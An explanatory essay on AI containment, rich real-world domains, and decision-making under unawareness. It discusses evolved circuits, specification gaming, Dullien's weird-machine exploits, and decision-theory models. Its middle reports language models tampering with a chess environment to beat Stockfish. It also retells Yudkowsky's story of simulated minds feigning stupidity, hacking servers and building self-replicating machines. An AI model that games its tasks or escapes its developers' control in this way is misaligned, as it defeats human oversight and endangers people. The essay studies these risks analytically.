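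Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own work, so proving it safe would mean proving every program safe. CSER answers that engineers could design a system that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER also points out that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, yet we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. People choose which calculations to do for a reason, and presumably a superintelligence would too.

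Alfonseca and colleagues think a restricted system would be of little use against problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is an engineering judgement, and nothing in computability theory supports it.

The third premise also demands more than safety requires. The test has to let every harmless program run, but a cautious overseer could block any program that nobody has proved safe. If the proofs were sound, this overseer would never allow a harmful program, though it would stop many harmless ones. In the 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they say this only of "total containment", and add that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as we like, though never zero. An overseer that makes errors could still be safe if all of them were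 false alarms.

An overseer can sometimes avoid the prediction problem by removing the harmful operation in the second premise. A web browser, for example, runs code from strangers without working out what each program will do. It protects the user's private files by giving the code no command for reading them. If the browser has no flaws, this limit holds for every program, including those that never halt.

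Another reply is that real computers are finite. A computer with a fixed memory and no new input has a limited number of states, so it must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An observer with enough time can therefore always find out whether it halts. But 300 bits of memory already allow 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding out is therefore possible in principle but, roughly as with chess, can be infeasible in practice.

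The proof doesn't depend on intelligence. Its premises fit any program, however stupid, that can run other programs and has a harmful command. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use billions of programs every day without formal proof of their safety, and have good practical reasons for confidence in them. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified in a superintelligence, but nothing in the proof implies that containment gets harder as a machine gets smarter.

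The failure of the proof does not make containment easy, either. CSER warns that complex programs can still have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice. *Formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets a specification, has worked for tasks such as scheduling trains, where engineers can state exactly what must never happen (for example, two trains occupying the same stretch of track). Nobody has an equally exact definition of harm for a system that gives people advice. Real programming languages have no HarmHumans() command, and the same line of code can email a birthday greeting or a blackmail threat.

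## A game and the machine that runs it

Schaeffer's checkers program can get at least a draw against any opponent who only makes checkers moves, but the proof does not cover an opponent who unplugs the computer. Every solved game has this gap, because a real match needs players, a board or a computer, and someone to record the result. A complete list of options in the logical game is also complete for the match only if nothing except the moves can affect who wins.

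### Winning at chess without chess moves

Yudkowsky listed ways to win a real game of chess. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy or a promise to lose future games, drug them, or shoot them. The player could also swap pieces while the opponent looks away, pay the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

One item on the list is a chess move that the player picks because it is especially likely to fool this particular opponent. A list of legal moves would include it, but the rules alone don't explain why it is a good choice, since that depends on the opponent's mind. Another item bypasses chess. For example, a player who only wants the prize money might get the same amount some other way.

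In the strangest example, a chess computer uses its own badly designed circuits as a radio, connects to a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent on the Internet. No machine is known to have done all of this, but the first step is more plausible than it sounds.

### Circuits that nobody designed

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. He wanted a block of 100 logic cells on the chip to tell two tones apart, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but he provided no clock or other timing parts. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' cycles last around a hundred thousand times longer, so many people thought the task was impossible.

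Thompson designed the circuit with a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure that imitates natural selection and, in this case, used no knowledge of electronics. A computer started with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each into the chip, and scored how much the output voltage differed between the two tones. It then made fifty new strings, mostly by copying and mixing the better ones and flipping a few bits at random. It repeated this for two to three weeks, testing about 250,000 strings out of roughly 10⁵⁴² possible ones, and the final circuit appeared to work perfectly.

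Only 32 cells mattered to the result. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well if Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. The circuit had evolved at about 31°C, and it made errors when a light bulb heated the chip to 43°C or a cool evening breeze brought it down to 23.5°C. Loading the same bits into another part of the chip lowered the score by about 7%.

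A digital designer treats each cell as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1, and so expects a cell with no connection to the output to have no effect on it. But a gate is made of transistors, which can also take voltages in between, and selection acted on what the transistors actually did. Thompson could in principle have listed all 10⁵⁴² settings before he started, but the usual description of the chip would have been wrong about what some of them do.

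In a later experiment, even the parts list was incomplete. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, and the target was 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so the scoring also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give selection something to build on.

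Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly, because they amplified radio signals from nearby PCs that were steady enough during the two-millisecond test. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The genetic algorithm had no representation of a radio and selected circuits only by their scores.

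The experimenters meant the options to be ways of connecting ten transistors, but the switches, the board and the rest of the laboratory were also available. Bird and Layzell report that earlier circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as an electrical path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

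According to Bird and Layzell, a simulation could not have produced the evolved radio, because its programmer must decide in advance which influences to include. A simulation excludes radio waves that nobody programmed, but that may not make the domain narrow, because the simulation is itself a program and its programmer may not know everything it can do.

### Five in a row on an infinite board

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, students in a 1997 graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares at enormous distances. Opening with such a move won many games, so selection favoured versions that did it. The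 opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

Suppose an opponent's program stores every square of a grid large enough to include the new mark. If the mark is a million squares up and a million across, the grid has 10¹² squares. At one byte per square, it would fill a terabyte, thousands of times the memory of a desktop computer in 1997. A program that stored only the coordinates of each mark would have needed just a few more bytes, so the move would have wasted a turn. Whether the move wins therefore depends on how the opponent is programmed, even though the rules are the same.

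The students thought of a move as a way to build or block a line. The board was infinite, so the distant square was always legal, but nobody studying the rules would have seen any point in playing there. The network did not need to understand memory or crashes, because versions that made the move won more often and so left more copies.

Similar things happened in simulations of physics. Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier. Some of the evolved programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulation scored the landing as perfectly gentle. William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got a solution with every atom at the same point. His physicist collaborators corrected their model, and the search then broke a different law of physics. Arbital's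 nearest unblocked strategy can therefore occur even when the searcher is not intelligent.

Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the collection shows that such surprises happen but not how often. They also warn that a surprise tends to look predictable afterwards. In many of the cases, the researchers could fix the fault once they had seen it, which is good enough in a laboratory but not where the first failure does serious harm.

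### Language models told to win at chess

Unlike a genetic algorithm, which tries changes blindly, a language model can read its instructions and reason about the computer it is using. In early 2025 the AI safety organisation Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. Each model had a scratchpad for its reasoning, and the researchers ran hundreds of trials per model.

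According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game's environment in more than a third of its trials, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about a tenth. The researchers had not hinted to either that this was possible. Only o1-preview succeeded, in a few percent of trials. Some older models tried only after a hint, and two newer ones, o1 and o3-mini, did not try at all. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

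None of the seven had a realistic chance of winning by playing good chess, so someone who knew only their playing strength would have predicted no wins. Palisade's researchers told TIME to treat the rates as approximate, because companies change their models without notice. They had seen o1-preview tamper more often in preliminary tests, and thought OpenAI might have tightened its safeguards since then.

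Two later studies looked for similar behaviour in other games and set-ups. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models played tic-tac-toe on a computer, and some altered the game's environment instead of playing. When the instructions emphasised not losing, models often left the game, which is not one of the usual outcomes of win, loss and draw.

*CheatBench* (2026) repeated a different chess evaluation, in which a model cheats if it gets help from a chess engine during the game. The original instructions told the model that the test measured its ability to beat the best chess programs. The researchers changed only this sentence, telling the model instead that the test measured its chess ability "with other players". Cheating fell sharply in both models and disappeared in one. *CheatBench* suggests that an impossible task leaves a model unsure what the testers expect.

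If so, clearer instructions can prevent a lot of tampering, but they do not narrow the domain. The engine was just as easy to reach after the wording changed. The tests measure what a model tends to do, so they cannot establish a bound, which would have to cover everything the model could do.

### Intended and actual states

The security researcher Thomas Dullien offers a precise way to describe the gap between a game and the machine that runs it. Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, starts from the *intended machine*, the flawless program that a developer had in mind. It consists of a set of states and rules for how each input leads from one state to another. The actual program imitates this machine on a computer, which has many more states of its own. Dullien divides them into three groups:

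- *Sane states* represent a state of the intended machine.
- *Transitory states* occur on the way from one sane state to the next, and always lead there whatever the user does.
- *Weird states* are all the rest.

Suppose a tic-tac-toe program stores each square in two bits, with 00 for blank, 01 for X and 10 for O. Nine squares take 18 bits, which allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns, but players can reach only 5,478 positions. The other 98% of patterns include a board of nine Xs and boards where some square holds 11, which has no assigned meaning. If a memory fault turns a blank into an O when it is X's turn, the board has more Os than Xs. Backward induction did not label this board, so the guarantee of a draw no longer applies, and what happens next depends on the program's code.

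A program in a weird state usually keeps running and applies its normal steps to data they were not meant to handle. The user's inputs then work like instructions for a new computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a *weird machine*. An *exploit* is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

His own example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. If a user sends a new password with a secret, the server stores both. If the password is already stored, the server prints its secret and deletes the pair. The security rule is that nobody can get someone else's secret more easily than by guessing the password from about 4.3 billion possibilities. The attacker may pause the program once, at any moment, and flip any one bit of memory outside a few protected cells.

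One version of the server saves time by storing a third number with each pair, the address of the next entry. By flipping one bit of an address, the attacker can make the program start reading an entry one cell too late:

| Cell | What the server stored | What the program now takes it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacker's password | |
| 2 | Attacker's secret | A password |
| 3 | Address of the next entry | A secret |
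| 4 | Defender's password | Address of the next entry |
| 5 | Defender's secret | |

The attacker now sends their own secret as if it were a password. The program finds a match, deletes what it treats as an entry, and writes a new address into the fourth cell, replacing the defender's password. The attacker can work out this address in advance and send it to the server, which returns the defender's secret. After the flip, the attacker only sent passwords, and the program ran its steps in an order that its code allows.

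Dullien says experts have repeatedly judged faults harmless that someone later exploited. He compares blocking one method of attack to banning one idiom in a programming language, because an attacker can usually find another way to write the same program. He prefers defences that detect a large class of weird states and stop the program, whatever the attacker meant to do next.

Dullien's result for a second version of the server is more encouraging. This version keeps its pairs in a plain table and searches it from the beginning each time. Flipping a bit can still put it in a weird state, such as one where two entries have the same password. But Dullien goes through every kind of change that one flip can cause, and argues that an attacker without the flip could get the same information in at most 10,000 extra steps. Even if all of these steps were guesses, the chance that any of them found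 a given password would be only about 1 in 430,000. The slower, simpler program is therefore safe against this attacker.

The proof assumes that the server is secure when its memory is intact, that the attacker flips only one bit, and that the protected cells and the program stay unchanged. It also treats the computer as a set of bits and leaves out its temperature, power supply and radio emissions. Thompson's chip would have looked harmless in a description like that, and several of its working cells would have appeared to be connected to nothing.

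## The argument that almost all real-world domains are rich

Dullien's description of the server leaves out its heat and radio emissions, and Yudkowsky expects nearly every description of a real system to have similar gaps, because most real things are causally connected, or "entangled", with many other real things. In *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, on Arbital, he concludes that almost all real-world problems belong to rich domains, or may, for all we know.

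### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky gives this reason in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument might run as follows:

1. Most things in the real world affect many others, and many others affect them.
2. An agent can use some of these connections to reach its goals.
3. People do not know all the connections that an agent could use.
4. A smarter agent may find some that people have missed.

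Therefore, in almost any real-world domain, people can neither search all the good strategies nor easily rule outcomes out.

A wooden bishop, unlike one in logical chess, reflects light into the opponent's eyes and can be hidden up a sleeve. The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third will be true as long as science is unfinished. The second is true of only some connections. The fourth is only that a smarter agent *may* find something, which seems too weak to support a conclusion about almost all real-world domains.

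It is strong enough for richness, though, because the bound condition depends on what people know. If nobody can rule out that an agent could open a certain lock, nobody has a bound, so the domain can be rich even if the lock is in fact perfect.

But being unable to rule out a route is not evidence that one exists. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) responds to the view that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence will find it. He argues that the agent would have to find such a flaw, have the information and access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how the particular system is built, and does not follow from the agent's intelligence.

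### A probability of one in three

Since "almost all" and "could" are vague, Yudkowsky also offers a version with a number. He says we should assign at least a 1/3 probability to any superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a system that can only report whether a mathematical statement has a proof.

This version is only about superintelligent agents, whereas the original was about domains. The probability is a degree of confidence, because nobody has a collection of superintelligences from which to measure a frequency.

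Arbital does not derive the one-third figure, and it labels the article a work in progress. Cases like Thompson's evolved circuit can't be used to estimate a rate, because people collected them for being surprising. The figure seems to be a judgement about where the burden of proof should lie.

Suppose a developer wants the probability that an agent is uncontainable to be below one in a million. Starting from 1/3, the developer needs evidence about 500,000 times more likely if the agent is containable than if it isn't. A few uneventful months of testing would be far too weak, since an uncontainable agent might also behave well for that long. A proof that bounds the outcome might be enough, if its assumptions are secure. Starting from 1% still requires a factor of about 10,000, so the exact starting figure matters less than requiring developers to demonstrate narrowness.

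The figure of 1/3 is harder to defend as a minimum for every system above the threshold. An agent that can only name one of three colours has more options than the proof reporter, so it gets the same minimum as an agent with full Internet access. Yudkowsky can give the second agent a higher probability, but he offers no reason why a third possible answer should be enough to raise the first agent's probability to 1/3.

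### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky's main illustration of the argument is his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world much like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, a star begins to change every second, becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, with the changes timed so that their light reaches Earth in sequence. People read each change as one bit. The changes stop after a month and a half, leaving 4,194,304 bits that form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns.

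Physicists and cryptographers spend ten years on this one grid. Some think it shows objects in five-dimensional space, and others think it encodes cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. To guard against theories that fit only the data they were built on, the researchers show bright students just the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The second grid is consistent with small movements of the five-dimensional objects, but it doesn't match anything the leading cell theories predicted. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth the researchers can predict almost exactly what they will see.

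Thousands of years later, people realise that the senders are trying to teach them the word for "rock". They conclude that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer and that the senders are not very bright. So they pretend to be stupid too. They talk the senders into giving them Internet access, break into servers, and read physics papers. They then send orders to laboratories and get an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build better machines. All this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people in the simulation.

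The simulated humans represent an AI, and the senders represent its developers. If the senders' days are as long as ours, the humans have about 1,900 years to think for every second that passes for the senders. The senders believed they were showing a beginner some simple pictures, and never considered what the pictures revealed about their physics or their minds. This illustrates the third and fourth premises.

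But Yudkowsky also invented the senders' world, including the breakable servers, the laboratories that fill orders from strangers, and the helpful person with the vials. We therefore can't learn from the story how often such routes exist. The humans in it also have more time and more people as well as more intelligence, so a reader can't tell how much of their success is due to being smarter.

The story is more convincing about limits. Yudkowsky agrees with people who object that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much about the world, and he states the limit: on average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But within that limit, 4,194,304 bits could single out one hypothesis among 2^4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Repetition in the grid lowers this figure, but not enough to be reassuring. A limit helps only if it is low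 enough to rule out the outcome people are worried about, and Yudkowsky compares overlooking this to wearing a flame-retardant suit near a supernova because the supernova's power output is bounded.

### What a falling apple reveals

Outside the fiction, Yudkowsky goes further and claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would be actively considering Einstein's.

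A computational physicist disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples falling in a video move down side by side. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the pull between them is less than 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. To explain the fall by gravity, the reasoner would have to imagine an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground just pulls on things.

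In the 18th century, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses by isolating it, using a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance inside a case that kept out draughts. The physicist argues in the post that nobody performs an experiment like this by accident. The post also invites readers to deduce relativity from pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that don't model relativity.

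One commenter replied that general relativity may not be an exotic hypothesis for a superintelligence. The theory's central equation fits on one line, and it predicts nearly the same motion as Newton's law for everyday objects. People may find Newton's theory simpler only because of how they learn physics. If so, webcam footage gives no reason to drop either theory.

Both sides can be right, because an agent may think of the correct theory very early and still be unable to tell it from a thousand rivals without the right instrument. Even so, its developers can't assume it will consider only the theories they have. The physicist also grants that a real AI would have far more to work with than two or three frames.

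### Influence without control

In his notes on the argument, Yudkowsky describes a real connection that he thinks no agent could use. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but a 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by only about 5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second squared, and moving the pebble ten metres changes this by less than one part in ten million. He doubts that even an AI could isolate an effect that it could control.

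To use a connection, an agent must be able to change the cause, and different changes must produce different results that matter to its goal. It must also know, at least roughly, which change leads to which result. An agent can't use a throw of the pebble because the effect is so small. Other connections are unusable because they have large effects that nobody can predict.

Pinball is an example of the latter. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹² ≈ 240 million, to the size of the bumper. Systems that magnify tiny differences like this are called *chaotic*. Shifting the ball by one atom's width would change where it goes after a dozen bounces, but no player, however clever, could use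 this to steer it.

This bounds some strategies without anyone having to list them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies it to a kind of story people sometimes tell about superintelligence, in which an AI in a box says something that slightly alters your tone of voice with the next person you meet, and a chain of events that no human could follow ends in factories that kill everyone. Such a plan would have to predict chaotic systems at several points, so it would fail for any planner. Weather forecasts stop being useful after about ten days. Some brain activity may become unpredictable in less than a second, which would make it hard to manipulate people by simulating them in detail.

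An agent can often avoid the unpredictable parts of a problem. A pinball player can aim away from the bumpers, and a commenter on an essay by Heninger and Johnson observed that a capable planner would choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. An agent can also correct errors as they appear. Another commenter, on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, argued that the better you can control an outcome, the less you need to forecast it far in advance. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which normally swings chaotically but can be held upright by rapid vibration.

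The same post objects that a simple version of the argument from chaos would apply to humans too. If chaos made all planning futile, humans could not have transformed the world as they have. Anyone who claims that chaos protects people from a smarter agent would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth using. It would be odd to believe this while expecting science to keep advancing.

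### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, give a more careful version. They accept that AI will surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science, but think that the advantage of being smarter shrinks as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one by a wide margin for a few days, but after that neither does much better than the historical average. Companies and countries involve many people who are hard to predict, so Barak and Edelman expect the advantage to shrink in a similar way when planning for them.

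As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, although they earned only a third as much as these chief executives. If processing information quickly were the key to running a large organisation, Barak and Edelman would expect its leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

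They also object to comparing an AI with unaided humans, because people competing with a long-term AI strategist would have AI engineers and advisers of their own. In a later discussion, Edelman, writing as benedelman, added that people might be able to hold a hostile AI in check by coordinating and threatening retaliation, so long as it was not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries. That condition assumes much of what the argument was supposed to show.

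AI Impacts offers another explanation of the Swedish scores. If companies also want charisma, and few people have both extreme charisma and extreme intelligence, boards will hire people who are fairly high in both. We could then infer little from the scores about an agent that did not face this trade-off. AI Impacts thinks the advantage of intelligence may be smaller than people expect, but that the argument does not show that it is close to zero. It also thinks people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence.

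Chaos also does not remove every long-term advantage. Nobody can predict next decade's markets in detail, but someone who gains money and better technology this year will probably be in a stronger position whatever the markets do.

A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's post raised the more serious difficulty for a list of threats. An AI needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so a reassuring argument has to cover every possible strategy. Some unforeseen strategies are also very short. The evolved player in the five-in-a-row tournament crashed its opponents with one distant move, which required no forecasting. Barak and Edelman give a good reason to doubt elaborate plans that unfold over decades, but their reasoning is much weaker against unforeseen strategies that work immediately.

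### A simulation with a fixed list

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried to measure how much intelligence helps. In his simulation, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. One hundred hypotheses could prove useful, and the harder scenarios include another 900 that never do. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others.

An agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses would help, its chance of choosing a helpful one is

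β + (1 − β)r.

When r is close to zero, this is close to β, so an agent with β = 0.9 finds helpful hypotheses about nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. The gap shrinks as r grows. In the simulation, the smarter agent finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the other. A perfect planner, with β = 1, was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as the agent with β = 0.9. Luuk infers that further sophistication would add little.

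The small gain at the top mostly reflects how he defined intelligence. An agent with β = 0.9 already makes the best available choice at least nine times out of ten, so by his formula a perfect agent can be at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as fast. (The simulation can slightly exceed this because the formula assumes a fixed mix of hypotheses, while the simulated agents remove each one they test.)

More importantly, every hypothesis is in the program before the agent starts. The agent unlocks new hypotheses as it goes, which Luuk describes as a miniature version of an AI improving itself, but these all come from the original hundred. All his agents, even one that chooses almost at random, end up making roughly the same number of discoveries, and the smarter ones just make them sooner. The model can't represent an agent that thinks of something nobody had listed. It therefore assumes a domain whose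 options can be listed, and can't be used to estimate how much intelligence would help in other domains. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

Luuk's point about delays is more useful. When each test takes 100 units of time, to represent laboratory work, even the perfect planner needs 902 units to finish. When each test takes one unit, as it might on a computer, the planner needs 9.4. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, and more intelligence could not have removed all of that wait. But the simulation doesn't allow for better instruments, which might shorten later tests, and the delay affects only routes that require new experiments. Luuk accepts that an agent could move quickly in a purely digital setting, or where existing knowledge is enough.

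### Unexpected options and powerful ones

An agent may have options that nobody can foresee and still have little power over a particular outcome. For example, a chemist whose recipes nobody can foresee can't turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, though they might well discover a new poison.

An agent can also be powerful without doing anything surprising. Luuk points to leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and caused enormous harm. Their options, such as imprisoning people or seizing crops, were familiar to everyone, and the harm came from how much they controlled.

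Yudkowsky's figure of 1/3 is the probability that people can't foresee or search an agent's options, not the probability of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten uncontainable agents in some setting had an unforeseen route to a particular harm. Starting from 1/3, the probability that an agent there had such a route would be about one in thirty, before considering whether it would want to take it. The one in ten depends heavily on what the agent is connected to, and would presumably be much lower for an agent that sets a greenhouse's temperature than for one that runs a bank's payment system.

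## Options missing from one's own list

A list of options can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to outwit the person who wrote it. Decision theorists study such omissions because their standard theory assumes the list is complete.

### Savage's small worlds

The American statistician Leonard Savage developed that theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

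| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| **Break it into the bowl** | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| **Break it into a saucer** | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| **Throw it away** | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The rows are the cook's options. The columns are *states of the world*, each describing everything relevant about the world. The cook gives each state a probability and each result a *utility*, a number for how much the cook wants it. The cook then picks the row with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

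Savage considers a cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelette, and so can't fill in the table of consequences. His remedy is to combine the two possible answers with whether the egg is good or rotten, which makes four states. He thinks this obviously works in general. But the cook can only add states for questions the cook has thought of.

Taken to its limit, Savage's theory would have people choose a single plan for the rest of their lives that covers everything that might happen. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do the work, and adds that people can't even plan a picnic or a game of chess this way. He compares his theory to the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasts it with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a *small world* as one where it is always feasible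 to look before you leap.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Savage's own words are a little milder. He calls the principle of looking before you leap "preposterous if carried to extremes", but still wants to study it because people can apply it after narrowing their attention to a simpler problem. He admits he can't give rules for choosing the simpler problem and leaves the choice to judgement and experience.

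Savage also explains how a small world should leave things out. If a cook has a dozen eggs and only one is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state in a world containing only that egg. In a world of all twelve eggs, it covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven. The small world merges these states without dropping any of them. This is harmless as long as the condition of the other eggs doesn't affect the decision.

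### Possibilities without a name

Now suppose the cook likes omelettes runny and has never heard of salmonella, a bacterium that can make people ill. The "good egg" column includes eggs with and without salmonella, and the table lists a six-egg omelette as the outcome for both. The cook has made a small world by accident and can't split the column, because the cook doesn't know that good eggs can differ in this way.

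*Unawareness* means that a decision maker's own description of the world leaves out some possibilities altogether. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, distinguishes it from a lack of information. A cook who has heard of salmonella but doesn't know whether a particular egg carries it lacks information, and can still give that possibility a probability, however small. A cook who has never heard of salmonella is unaware of the possibility and has no probability for it at all.

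A cook who is certain that an egg has no salmonella behaves differently from one who has never heard of salmonella. Suppose the egg seller's small print promises $100 if the egg carries salmonella. The certain cook will ignore that promise, but would be delighted by a promise of $100 if the egg is free of salmonella. The cook who has never heard of salmonella ignores both promises. In Schipper's terms, an event is *null* for someone if what they would get in that event makes no difference to their choices. Someone is unaware of an event if both the event and its opposite are null for them. Under ordinary probability this can't happen, because the two probabilities must add up to one. Unawareness is also hard to test by asking, since asking about salmonella makes the cook aware of it.

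The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper represent unawareness with several sets of states, arranged from poorer to richer vocabulary. The unaware cook's set has two states, "good" and "rotten". A richer set has four, because it also specifies whether the egg carries salmonella. Leaving out salmonella reduces each of the four states to one of the two. In the poorer set, "the egg carries salmonella" is neither true nor false, because its vocabulary can't express the claim.

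In this model, nobody can know that they are unaware of salmonella in particular, because knowing this would require having the idea of salmonella. People can still suspect there is something they haven't thought of.

Another approach works out a person's list from their choices. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, describe models in which people choose between menus of later opportunities. Someone who would pay to put off choosing between fish and steak until this evening must think something could change their mind by then. From enough choices like this, an economist can reconstruct a *subjective state space*, the set of possibilities the person acts on. This set shows what the person has taken into account, but not what they have missed.

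Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number doesn't add the missing options to the list either. A gambler who doesn't know whether a coin is fair might say that its chance of landing heads is between 45% and 55%. But Svetlova and van Elst (2014) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that models of this kind usually still assume that the list of states is complete. The gambler's range allows for a biased coin, but it leaves out any outcome other than heads or tails, such as a bystander catching the coin before it lands.

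### When a new possibility turns up

Someone who discovers a new possibility has to assign it some probability. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle saw this as a difficulty for probability theory. If a person gives five hypotheses 20% each and then thinks of a sixth, they must lower the probabilities of the first five, although no evidence has counted against them.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation called *reverse Bayesianism*. Schipper (2022) summarises it in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* as leaving the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities unchanged. If Shackle's sixth hypothesis gets 10%, the other five each fall from 20% to 18%, so they remain equally likely. If the person later rules out the sixth, ordinary Bayesian updating returns the others to 20% each.

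Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, extends the idea to people who learn a new distinction and new evidence at the same time. A patient has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. The doctor then explains that researchers have found two variants of C, and that the patient's tests rule out the second. The patient can update in two steps:

| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
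| Split C into its variants | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Rule out C2 and rescale | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

A is still twice as likely as B, as it should be, because the news did not concern either of them.

The rule does not fix how to split C. If the patient had given C1 a probability of 1/5 and C2 only 1/20, the final figures would have been 10/19, 5/19 and 4/19. The odds between A and B would again be two to one, but C1 would be more likely than before.

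Sometimes the rule gives almost no guidance. Suppose the doctor instead says the patient has a genetic marker the patient had never heard of, which people with any of the three diseases may or may not have. The patient has no earlier opinion about how often the marker occurs with each disease, so the new odds could be almost anything. Piermont compares such news to a paradigm shift, because it changes how a person sees every possibility they had considered. He thinks the rule is right not to settle the odds here, but this means a decision maker can't assume their old odds will still hold after they learn of something they had never considered.

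### Searching for unknown actions

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that is missing some of its own actions, rather than facts about the world, and knows that some may be missing. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, with probabilities that depend only on its present situation and the action. Usually the agent knows every available action. In their version, it starts out knowing only some of them and has a special action, *explore*, which may reveal another.

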